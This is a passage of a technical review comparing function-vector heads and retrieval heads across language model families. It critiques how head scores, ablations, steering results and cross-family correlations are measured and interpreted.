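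Large heads could also score higher simply because each one produces more of its layer's output. Pythia 1B has eight heads per layer and Pythia 2.8B has 32, so patching one head replaces a much larger share in Pythia 1B. If both models carried the same amount of task information, spreading it over fewer heads would give Pythia 1B a higher top score.

Neither explanation accounts for Llama 2 7B. Like Pythia 6.9B, it has 1,024 heads of dimension 128 in 32 layers, and the two models have almost the same number of parameters, but only Llama 2 has unusually low scores. The choice of tasks and prompts may also matter, since the best head Todd and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B scored about 0.047, not far below the 0.053 of their best head in GPT-J.

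Scores are hard to compare between models because they are differences in probability. Suppose that patching a head raises the logit of the right answer by 1 in each of three models and leaves the other logits alone. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 on the shuffled prompt, the patch raises it to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. If it starts at 0.02, the patch raises it only to 0.05, a gain of 0.03. If it starts at 0.95, the patch raises it to 0.98, also a gain of 0.03. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would count only the first of these heads, although all three raise the logit by the same amount.

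Taking the top 2% of heads avoids this problem, but it always selects some heads, even if every score is noise, so the claim that every family has FV heads becomes true by definition. To find out whether the heads matter, researchers have to remove them or add their vector to a prompt.

### Whether the vector works

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy in all 12 models. They also built vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them to shuffled-label prompts from 40 tasks. In 11 models, this restored most of the accuracy they had with intact examples. Those 11 include Llama 2 7B and Pythia 70M, so a low FV score does not mean the vector will fail.

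The exception was Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt again suggest that the cause is head dimension, which is 80 in this model. But the vector worked in all four GPT-2 models, which have a head dimension of only 64. Head dimension relative to model size doesn't explain the exception either, since Pythia 2.8B has about 29 dimensions per billion parameters, while Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B passed the test with about 18.

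Shuffled prompts are also a fairly easy test. GPT-2 small passed it, but Adler and colleagues could not get the same model to give the right answer on prompts with no examples. With one version of their country-capital vector, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries but almost never the right one, so the vector conveyed little beyond the kind of answer.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, using the harder test, in which the prompt contains no examples. It covers up to 36 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, from 14 families including GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Falcon. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, country capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

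They first used settings close to those of Todd and colleagues. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, they built the vector from the top two or 16 heads, and for larger models from the top two or 64. They added it at normal strength and tried every layer. They then searched more widely, trying eight head counts from two to 1,024 and eight strengths from half to 64 times normal. They also tested Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, which don't require choosing heads.

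Da Silva and colleagues measured success by recovery, which is the model's accuracy with the vector divided by its accuracy with five examples. If a model scores 80% with examples and 60% with the vector, recovery is 75%. The table shows the share of all model-task pairs that passed each level of recovery.

| Method | 50% recovery | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
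| Function vector, wide search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the usual settings, the function vector reached less than half of five-example accuracy in more than half of the combinations. Searching a wider range of settings helped a great deal, but in about a quarter of the combinations no setting reached half of that accuracy.

The search also somewhat overstates accuracy. In a model with 32 layers, it covers 2,048 settings, and Da Silva and colleagues report the best result on a test set of only 50 word pairs. When true accuracy is around 70%, chance alone moves a score on 50 pairs by six or seven points in either direction, so the best of many similar settings will tend to look better than it is. Choosing the setting on one set of words and testing it on another would remove this bias.

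Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in which models responded to function vectors. GPT-J did well under a wide range of settings. Results were decent in OLMo and OLMo 2 but varied in Gemma 2, where the 27-billion-parameter model did especially badly. Many models from different families did poorly at translating out of English. Function vectors can also behave differently within one lineage. Models trained further after pretraining, such as chat versions, did better on average than their base models, particularly where the base model did badly.

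Da Silva and colleagues compared design features including the number of layers, the number of heads and head dimension, but none of them explained the differences. This is further evidence against head dimension as the main cause. Training data and training methods also differed between the models, and separating their effects would require training new models under controlled conditions.

### How many heads the vector needs

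Models differ in how many heads a working vector needs. For country capitals in GPT-J, a vector from just two of the model's 448 heads did nearly as well as any other. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task did not become effective until it included 128 of 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The low magnitude of vectors built from few heads probably doesn't explain this difference, because the search also multiplied them by up to 64.

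Da Silva and colleagues take the Mistral result as evidence against a small set of heads carrying the task. The result does count against a small set that the FV score can find. But heads that work only in combination can score low, so adding heads in order of score might bring in many unhelpful ones first. Searching for a small combination of heads that works in Mistral would distinguish these explanations.

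The best number of heads also depends on the task. Across models, vectors for past tenses, capitals and translation into English worked best with relatively few heads. For translation out of English, vectors from 64 or 128 heads did better than those from 32 or fewer.

The heads that matter may also vary between tasks. In GPT-J, the same few heads had the largest effects on every task, as Todd and colleagues had found. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads with the largest effects changed from task to task, so a score averaged over many tasks could leave out a head that matters a lot for one of them.

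The effect can still be concentrated in a few heads in newer models. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, scored the heads of two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models on seven tasks. In all four models, most heads had almost no effect and a few had a clear one. Their steering experiments worked best with a single head in Llama 3.1 8B and three to five heads in the other models. Their prompts contained examples of the task they were steering towards, so the vector had to supply less than in Da Silva and colleagues' test.

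### Whether a failed vector means that the heads are absent

A model can have FV heads even if its function vector fails, as in Pythia 2.8B. Removing that model's FV heads lowered its few-shot accuracy, so it was using them. Their summed average output still could not replace the examples.

A function vector can fail even when the heads work normally. Averaging head outputs across prompts may remove information that a head adapts to each prompt. Adding the summed outputs at one layer introduces the output of later heads earlier than usual, and the layers in between may distort it. The vector may also encode the task correctly but lack something else the model needs from the examples, such as the expected answer format.

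Adler and colleagues' mean-field method shows how much the construction of the vector matters. It ranks heads and builds the vector using the difference between a head's real output and the output predicted from its average attention. The vector therefore leaves out whatever the head would be expected to write after any colon. Adler and colleagues combined each way of choosing ten heads with each way of building the vector, and the table shows the resulting accuracy in Gemma 2 2B on prompts without examples.

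| Task | Patching heads, full outputs | Patching heads, differences | Mean-field heads, full outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
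| Average | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

With the same ten heads, accuracy rises from 0.47 to 0.87 on past tense and from 0.07 to 0.38 on currencies when the vector contains only the differences. A researcher who tried only the usual construction would have concluded that these heads hardly carry the currency task. Da Silva and colleagues used the usual construction throughout, so some of their failures may also be due to it.

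The choice of heads also matters, and it differs between the two models Adler and colleagues tested. In GPT-J, mean-field selection picks four to seven of the ten heads that patching picks, and the resulting vectors work about equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, it picks only two or three of the ten, though this is more than the 0.5 expected by chance among 208 heads. Patching picks heads in Gemma's layers 12 to 15 and ranks the same head first for all six tasks, while mean-field selection picks heads in layers 6 to 9 that vary more with the task.

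The two complete methods have nearly the same average accuracy in Gemma, 0.38 and 0.39, but their results differ widely by task. Mean-field heads are useless for capitals and currencies and much better for translation. One possible reason is that they sit earlier in the model and supply information that the patching heads later use, though the experiment doesn't test this. The mean-field ranking also isn't directly tied to the right answer, so a head can rank highly because something in the prompts unrelated to the task makes it depart from its average behaviour.

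In Gemma, two mostly different lists of heads can both produce a working past-tense vector, so a working vector doesn't show which heads the model normally relies on. Removing the heads on each list in turn would test this, ideally in models where the two lists differ as much as they do in Gemma.

### Function vectors that do not come from selected heads

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The largest difference was on hypernyms, the task of naming the category that something belongs to. Accuracy with the function vector was 0.085 in the base Llama model and 0.902 in the base Gemma model.

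Nadaf calls these vectors function vectors but computed them from the whole residual stream rather than from selected heads. For each task and layer, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with examples, then subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. The resulting vector includes the output of every head and MLP up to that layer, so the hypernym result is not direct evidence about whether Llama has FV heads for that task.

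Accuracy with a function vector may be a better measure of what each model can already do than of how its function vector heads behave. Across the 12 tasks, accuracy with the vector correlated with accuracy without examples or a vector at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Differences in existing ability could account for roughly half to three-quarters of the variation between tasks. The same problem affects any comparison of families. To interpret a vector that works in Gemma but fails in Llama, a researcher needs to know how well each model does the task unaided.

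Nadaf's prompts also name the task, with wording such as "The opposite of hot is" or "antonym(hot) =". The vector could therefore help without identifying the task, just by making the model answer immediately with a single word, as the examples do. Adding the vector for one task to prompts that name another would show how much of the benefit is specific to the task.

That ambiguity extends to Nadaf's finding that the vectors work across different wordings. In the base Llama model, the antonym vector scored 0.738 on the wording it came from and averaged 0.744 on seven others. For most tasks the score fell by less than 0.10 on new wordings, and moving between questions, statements and code-like prompts made no clear difference. This is good evidence that the vectors tolerate rephrasing. But every wording named the task and required the same kind of answer, so a vector that encoded only a general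 instruction to answer briefly would transfer just as well.

Nadaf also reports that the vectors work differently across families, based on the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. Adding the vector for naming an object's colour to the instruction-tuned Mistral model raised the share of prompts with the right answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens from 0.012 to 0.918. In the base Llama model, that share never exceeded 0.078 for country capitals, although accuracy with the vector reached 0.88. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write information about the answer itself in Mistral, but redirect later processing in Llama and Gemma.

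The measurements may exaggerate this difference. Nadaf counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the logit lens scores only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token scores, so if Nadaf's readings include that layer, a model about to write the right capital would score well there. The low reading would then mean that Llama usually writes something else first, such as a line break, or splits the answer into tokens differently from the reference. Scoring both measures on the same token would settle this.

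### What happens when the prompt changes form

Opiełka and colleagues made a larger change to the prompts. They used seven tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English with a letter as the answer. If a function vector represents only the task, the antonym vector should be similar in all three formats.

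Function vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within a format, even vectors for different tasks were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The separation between formats remained when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter, so it can't be due only to the difference between writing words and writing letters.

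This shows that the format dominates the vector, but vectors for the same task in different formats could still share some task information. Suppose the format accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length and the task for the other 10%. Two tasks in the same format would then have a similarity of about 0.9, as observed. The same task in two formats would have a similarity of only about 0.1, even if the task part were identical in both and the format parts were orthogonal. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing tasks would reveal any small shared part.

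Opiełka and colleagues' patching results suggest that there is. They took a head's average output from one format and patched it into a shuffled prompt in another. For Llama 3.1 70B, the table shows how much the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer on average. The last column shows how many of the top five heads were also among the five usual FV heads.

| Output from | Patched into | Best head's effect | Usual FV heads in the top five |
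|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

A head's output from multiple-choice antonym prompts can thus help the model produce an antonym in an open-ended prompt, despite the low similarity between the vectors. Output from open-ended prompts hardly helps on multiple-choice ones, probably because task information is not enough to choose a letter. The model also has to compare the options, and an average over many prompts does not identify the correct letter for a particular prompt. Patching in the output for a *different* multiple-choice task would show how much of the 0.23 comes from task information and how much from displacing the misleading output of the shuffled prompt.

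The top-ranked heads also vary with prompt format, though less than the vectors do. In the same model, three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten only for multiple choice. Even the three shared heads had nearly orthogonal outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the task and not on the format. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity of its outputs on every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities, *S*, with a table *C* that contains 1 if both prompts show the same task and 0 if they don't:

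$$\mathrm{concept\ score}(h) = \rho(S_h, C)$$

Here *ρ* is the rank correlation. A head scores high if it writes similar outputs for antonyms in English, in French and in multiple choice, and different outputs for synonyms. It scores low if it writes similar outputs for all multiple-choice prompts, whatever the task. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. These heads differ from Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word.

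The concept score and the FV score pick mostly different heads:

| Model | Shared in the top 20 | By chance | Shared in the top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that represent a task abstractly are separate from those that cause the model to do it. The lists of the top 20 heads of each kind support this, since they share few or no heads. The top 100 lists complicate it, since they share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance. Both kinds of head are common in the same layers, so depth alone may explain part of that excess.

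Function vectors and concept vectors also steer the models differently. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed examples of one task with English-to-French translations, then added a vector for the other task. One prompt ended with "salty", which Llama 3.1 70B would normally have begun translating into French. The antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts instead favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from.

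Function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. But concept vectors did almost nothing on prompts without examples, and patching did not identify their heads, even across formats. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

Function vectors from French prompts also made French answers more likely across the tasks in the two larger models, but this effect was negligible in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The influence of the prompt's language on a function vector therefore varied more with model size than between the Llama and Qwen families.

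## Whether retrieval heads are the same thing in different model families

Retrieval heads look more uniform across model families than function vectors do. In all four families that Wu and colleagues tested, 3 to 6% of heads had a copy score above 0.1. But two models with similar shares of retrieval heads can still differ in where those heads are, when they formed and how much performance drops without them.

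### What "the same" can mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a head in one model can correspond to a head in another:

- function: both heads do the same job, judged by the same test
- position: both are in the same layer, or equally far up the model
- development: both appear at a similar point in training
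- relations: both work with other heads in the same way, as every induction head does with an earlier previous-token head
- configuration: their weights or activations have a similar geometry

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott compares the problem of matching heads across models to neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell but researchers can still classify cells by what they do and how they connect. Trott treats only a shared function as strictly necessary for heads to count as the same. The other criteria show how far the similarity extends. Studies of retrieval heads often add two looser comparisons, the share of heads that qualify and how much performance drops without them.

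Trott tested the scheme on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has nine versions, trained on the same data from different random seeds. Strong attention to the previous token tended to appear at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed or size. The depth of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and depth varied even more between sizes. Trott measured only attention, so heads with the same attention pattern may still affect the output differently.

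The evidence on when retrieval heads form is much thinner, because Bayram's series of checkpoints comes from a single OLMo 2 run.

### Heads keep their roles within a lineage

When one model is trained from another, the same numbered heads act as retrieval heads in both. Wu and colleagues compared copy scores head by head and found a Pearson correlation above 0.8 between each base model and its descendants. The descendants included a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on long texts, a chat version of Qwen1.5 14B, and Mixtral 8x7B, whose developers seem to have built it from Mistral 7B.

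Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, saw the same continuity in models they trained from scratch, first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144 tokens. In three designs with 0.6 billion parameters, nearly every head that passed the copy-score test before the long-text stage still passed after it. In one design, the average number of passing heads rose from four to seven, and the original four were all still among them.

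The largest change so far comes from models that learn to handle images, video and sound. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 checkpoints, scoring heads by their attention from the question to the evidence. On text tasks, the head rankings in the adapted models stayed close to those in their original models, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in the SALMONN models, which add sound to a model that already accepts images.

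The inherited heads also work on audio and video. Wang and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a video, either as speech or as text on the screen. In each of eight models, 69 to 83% of the top heads were the same for speech and on-screen text. Removing the top 5% of heads in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B cut accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%.

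Because retrieval heads can persist through further training, a long list of related models can provide less evidence than its length suggests. Wu and colleagues' 11 models come from only about six separate training runs, because five are further-trained versions of others on the list. All four text-only models in the 2026 comparison are Qwen models, so the comparison shows that heads survive adaptation but provides little evidence about whether they are the same in models from different developers.

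### Why head numbers do not match between families

Wu and colleagues found a correlation below 0.1 between the retrieval heads of models from different families, which they attribute to different pretraining recipes. But comparing heads by number would almost certainly give a low correlation anyway, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

Suppose two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads, with two retrieval heads in every layer of the upper half. Each retrieval head scores 1 and every other head scores 0. The models then have the same number of retrieval heads, with the same depths and scores. But because the order of heads within each layer is random, only about two of the 32 retrieval heads in one model will have the same layer and head number as a retrieval head in the other. The expected correlation between the two models' scores over all 1,024 heads is 0.03.

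More generally, if two models differ only in the order of heads within each layer, the expected correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between layers:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between layers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

If the 32 retrieval heads were all in the same four layers, eight to a layer, the expected correlation would rise to 0.23. A correlation below 0.1 is therefore some evidence against retrieval heads being concentrated in the same few layers in every family, but it isn't evidence that the heads work differently.

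Changing only the random seed can move the heads to different layers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained the same 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories, with an added task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six versions learned the task. Xu looked for the heads whose output had come to depend most on the code word. In one version, these were four heads in the first layer. In the other five, they were in the last three of the eight layers.

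In the version with first-layer heads, removing those four cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing four other first-layer heads did no harm, nor did removing the heads whose numbers Xu had picked out in a second version. But removing the first version's four head numbers from the second version cut accuracy there from 53% to 25%, and Xu concludes that both versions use those heads. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and Xu compared the damage only with that from removing random heads in the last two layers, so losing any four first-layer heads might have hurt the second version.

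Xu's model is tiny and the task is artificial, so larger models may vary less from run to run. But most comparisons between families use one model from each, so they can't show whether a difference comes from the family or from the training run.

### The same needles in four models

Running the same test on every model avoids the problem of head numbers, and Bayram did this with four models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Bayram fixed each haystack, passphrase and needle position before tokenizing. Bayram kept only samples that fit every model's length limits, so all four models received identical texts. A head passed if, in more than 10% of samples, the token it attended to most at the answer position was in the needle.

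| Model | Heads that passed | Share of all heads | Range over three random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42 | 4.1% | 33–42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 4.6% | 47–50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 7.5% | 58–63 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 8.5% | 81–87 |

The counts vary little with new samples, so the random choice of needles doesn't explain why OLMo 2 has twice as many as Llama 2, but the choice of test might. Bayram also scored the heads in two models with a version of the copy score. The Jaccard overlap between the two tests' lists was 0.22 in Qwen2.5 and 0.47 in OLMo 2, so lists of equal length shared about 36% and 64% of their heads. Tests can disagree as much in a Llama model. The query-focused and copy-score lists for Llama 3.1 8B share only eight of their top 32 heads.

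If a test suits one model better than another, a difference in the counts partly reflects the test. The same applies to ablation. Masking the listed heads reduced needle accuracy to zero in OLMo 2 but only to 58% in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 may have other ways to find a needle, or the test may have missed many of the heads that Qwen2.5 uses. The low overlap between the two tests makes the second explanation more likely.

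### How the intervention changes the comparison

Bayram's next experiment seems to reverse the ranking of the two models. Both models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Fast-rotating pairs distinguish nearby positions, and slow ones can still distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart. Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest of the 128 dimensions in each of the top 30 retrieval heads. Accuracy at 4,096 tokens fell to 89% in OLMo 2 and to 31% in Qwen2.5. Zeroing 16 random dimensions did little or no harm.

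OLMo 2 seems to depend more on its retrieval heads than Qwen2.5 does when Bayram removes them whole, but the reverse seems true when Bayram removes only their slow dimensions. In Qwen2.5, removing the slow dimensions of 30 heads did more harm than removing 58 heads completely. A head without its slow dimensions may attend to the wrong place and write something misleading, whereas other heads can take over for one that is removed completely. The texts also differed, since the whole-head test included shorter ones. Either way, a single figure for how much a model depends on its retrieval heads is hard to compare between families.

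A fixed number of heads can also hide an effect, as Bayram showed by zeroing the slow dimensions in more and more of two models' listed heads:

| Model | Heads altered | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30 of 101 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51 of 101 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 101 of 101 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 of 97 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 of 97 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 of 97 | 69.0 |

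Thirty heads are about half of the list in Qwen2.5 7B but less than a third in Mistral, so a researcher who altered 30 heads in every model would have concluded that Mistral doesn't use these dimensions for retrieval.

When Bayram altered half of the heads on each model's list, accuracy fell in all five models tested, which came from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. But in Mistral, altering other heads from the same layers reduced accuracy to zero, a much larger drop than altering the supposed retrieval heads caused. When Bayram chose heads by copy score instead, altering the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to zero and altering the others left it at 100%, so the first test had apparently picked the wrong heads in Mistral. When Bayram repeated the Mistral comparison with the first test's heads, altering the other heads left accuracy at 58.5% instead of zero, so these single-run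 figures are not very stable.

Bayram also reports that retrieval heads have smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5 and larger ones in OLMo 2, by about half a standard deviation in each case. The two Llama models show no reliable difference. The difference between Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 is real, but it probably has little to do with retrieval. Zeroing the dimensions with the largest query weights left OLMo 2's accuracy at 100%, and the size of these weights is arbitrary in a standard attention head because the key weights can offset it.

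The study has a single author, and nobody else has yet replicated it, although the code is public. Bayram rounded the models' weights to 8 bits to save memory. The list of retrieval heads in OLMo 2 was nearly the same at 16 bits, with 86 of 91 heads in common, but Bayram did not check the other models. The needle is always a sentence giving a secret passphrase, which the intact models find every time, so the results may not extend to facts that are harder to spot. These limitations cast little doubt on the contrast between retrieval heads and random heads in OLMo 2, which is as large as it could be, but the differences between models are less certain.

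### Different heads, same weak tasks

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared models by how much removing heads lowered accuracy on each task. They made eight fact-extraction tasks from US companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task and model, they ranked the heads by the query-focused score. They then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

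Within a model, removing the heads for one task also damaged the other tasks, so the tasks seem to share a pool of heads. Anand and colleagues compared two patterns between models using R², the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results account for. The amount of damage caused by removing each task's heads hardly matched, with an R² of 0.02 to 0.15 depending on the pair of models. The pattern of which tasks were damaged most matched better, at 0.18 to 0.59. The researchers conclude that the models use different populations of heads but that the same tasks are vulnerable in each.

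A simpler explanation for the low figures may be noise. If all eight lists in a model contain mostly the same heads, disabling the heads in any one list should do similar damage, and the small differences may be mostly noise. That noise won't match from one model to another, even if both retrieve facts in the same way.

Eight tasks is also a small sample. With one value per task, two unrelated sets of results would have an average R² of 0.14, and R² would have to be about 0.50 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. By that standard, the figures for damaging lists are no better than chance, and only the upper end of the range for vulnerable tasks is clearly better than chance.

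The agreement on vulnerable tasks might come from the tasks themselves. A question with a long answer, or with several similar figures nearby, could be the first to fail after any damage. Checking whether the same tasks fail when random heads are ablated would help rule this out. Anand and colleagues have good evidence that the heads carry the answers. Restoring the heads' normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the probability lost to ablation, while restoring random heads, or other heads from the same layers, did not.

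### How a model's design affects the count

Some differences between families come from how their designers arranged the attention heads, but Bayram concludes that retrieval heads spread across the groups in grouped-query attention and that sharing keys within a group does not inflate their count. Heads that share a set of keys may score alike, so Bayram checked Qwen2.5 7B, where seven heads share each set, and Llama 3.1 8B, where four do. Among groups with any retrieval heads, fewer than 4% consisted entirely of them.

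Retrieval heads cluster within groups more than this conclusion implies. In this run, the 58 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 fell into 27 of its 112 groups, compared with about 47 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1, 51 heads fell into 35 of 256 groups, again compared with about 47 by chance. Part of the clustering could arise because retrieval heads are more common in some layers. Still, the clustering is a reason to count groups as well as heads when comparing these models with Llama 2 or OLMo 2, where each head has its own keys.

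Head dimension has a larger effect on the share of heads that qualify. Tokui and colleagues trained models that differed only in whether they divided the same attention budget into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The table shows averages over three training runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter models, after training on long texts. The last column is the average score out of 100 on RULER, a set of long-text tasks that mostly test retrieval.

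| Head dimension | Heads that see the whole text | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changes, but their share nearly quadruples. The rule of thumb that about 5% of heads are retrieval heads may therefore reflect the head sizes that developers usually choose. If a model needs a certain number of retrieval heads, a design with fewer heads will have a higher share of them. Comparing the number of retrieval heads, or the fraction of attention weights that belong to them, could lead to different conclusions than comparing shares.

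Wider heads were also associated with better retrieval, although the scores varied a lot between runs. The designs ranked the same in models with 3 billion parameters, but each was run only once at that size. The benefit seems to come more from wide queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, than from wide values. It doesn't come mainly from changes to the heads during long-text training. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention weights at that stage, the widest design still gained 7.4 points and the narrowest gained nothing. Unfreezing them added about two points in every design.

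In these models, only one layer in four attends to the whole text. Heads in the other layers can attend only to the last 512 tokens, so they can't reach a distant needle directly, and Tokui and colleagues left them out of the count. Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 also mix the two kinds of layer. A share calculated over all of their heads will be lower than one calculated only over the heads that can attend to the whole text, and neither figure is directly comparable with the share in a Llama model, where every layer attends to the whole text. Tokui and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bertsch and colleagues, which found that choices such as sharing keys and values had a substantial combined effect on long-text performance.

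The contrast is greater in models that replace some or all of their attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) removed heads one at a time while models looked up entries in a 20-item dictionary. In ordinary transformers, the most important heads clustered in the upper layers. In models built on state-space layers, they were more scattered and individually weaker. In Zamba2, which combines the two designs, they were mostly near the attention layers. Wang and colleagues found their models' top heads in the middle and later-middle layers, so even among transformers the typical depth is only roughly the same. The measured depth may also depend on the test, because removing one head at a time tends to miss heads whose work other heads can take over.

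### Training that targets retrieval heads

If retrieval heads do the same job in every model family, training that targets them should help models in all of them. Ma and Okazaki's method trains a model to make its normal answers more likely relative to those it gives with retrieval heads masked. It improved long-text performance in all four models they tried, which came from three families.

The table shows the gain on HELMET, averaged over text lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The first column compares the trained model with the original. The second compares it with a model trained the same way, but with randomly chosen non-retrieval heads masked instead.

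| Model | Gain over the original model | Gain over masking other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Ma and Okazaki argue that the gains depend on how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama 3.1, a few heads have high copy scores and the rest have very low ones, so masking the top heads does a lot of damage and gives a clear training signal. In Qwen3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, more heads have moderate scores and can make up for the masked ones.

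The first column fits this explanation reasonably well, but the second does not. Olmo 3 Instruct has one of the less concentrated distributions, yet it benefits most from masking retrieval heads rather than other heads. This is partly because masking other heads made the model worse than it was before training. The second column better measures what retrieval heads contribute, since it removes the effect of the training procedure. Four models are too few to establish a link with concentration. The cut-off scores also differed, so Ma and Okazaki masked a larger share of heads in some models than in others.

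Wang and colleagues trained retrieval heads more directly, rewarding them for attending to the page of a document that answers a question. The share of questions for which the right page ranked first rose by 6.0 points in Qwen3-VL 8B, 5.7 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 2.2 in Gemma 3 12B. When the models had to find the right paragraph, table or figure, Gemma gained most, with 2.2 points compared with 1.5 and 0.8 for the two Qwen models. Some families gain more than others from a given kind of training, but the order changes with the task and the baseline.

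### What a researcher can predict in a new family

The most general finding of Wu and colleagues (2024) is that removing a small set of heads ruins retrieval, while removing random heads does little. This held up well in OLMo 2, a family they did not test. Gema and colleagues found that removing the heads chosen by LOCOS damaged retrieval much more than recall of well-known facts in all six of their models. Researchers can be fairly confident that a new transformer that does well on needle-in-a-haystack tests will also have such a set of heads.

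More specific predictions are more likely to be wrong. A predicted share of 3 to 6% would have been too low for Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 on Bayram's test, and far too low for Tokui and colleagues' models with wide heads. A method that works in one family may pick the wrong heads in another, as Bayram's first test apparently did in Mistral. Before drawing conclusions from a weak effect in a new model, a researcher should try a second test and remove a larger share of the listed heads.

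Predicting how families will differ requires knowing how much two training runs of the same model differ. If the number of retrieval heads varied as much between runs as it does between Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, there would be no family difference to explain. The nine versions of each small Pythia model could provide a first estimate, with needles placed in texts short enough for those models to handle.
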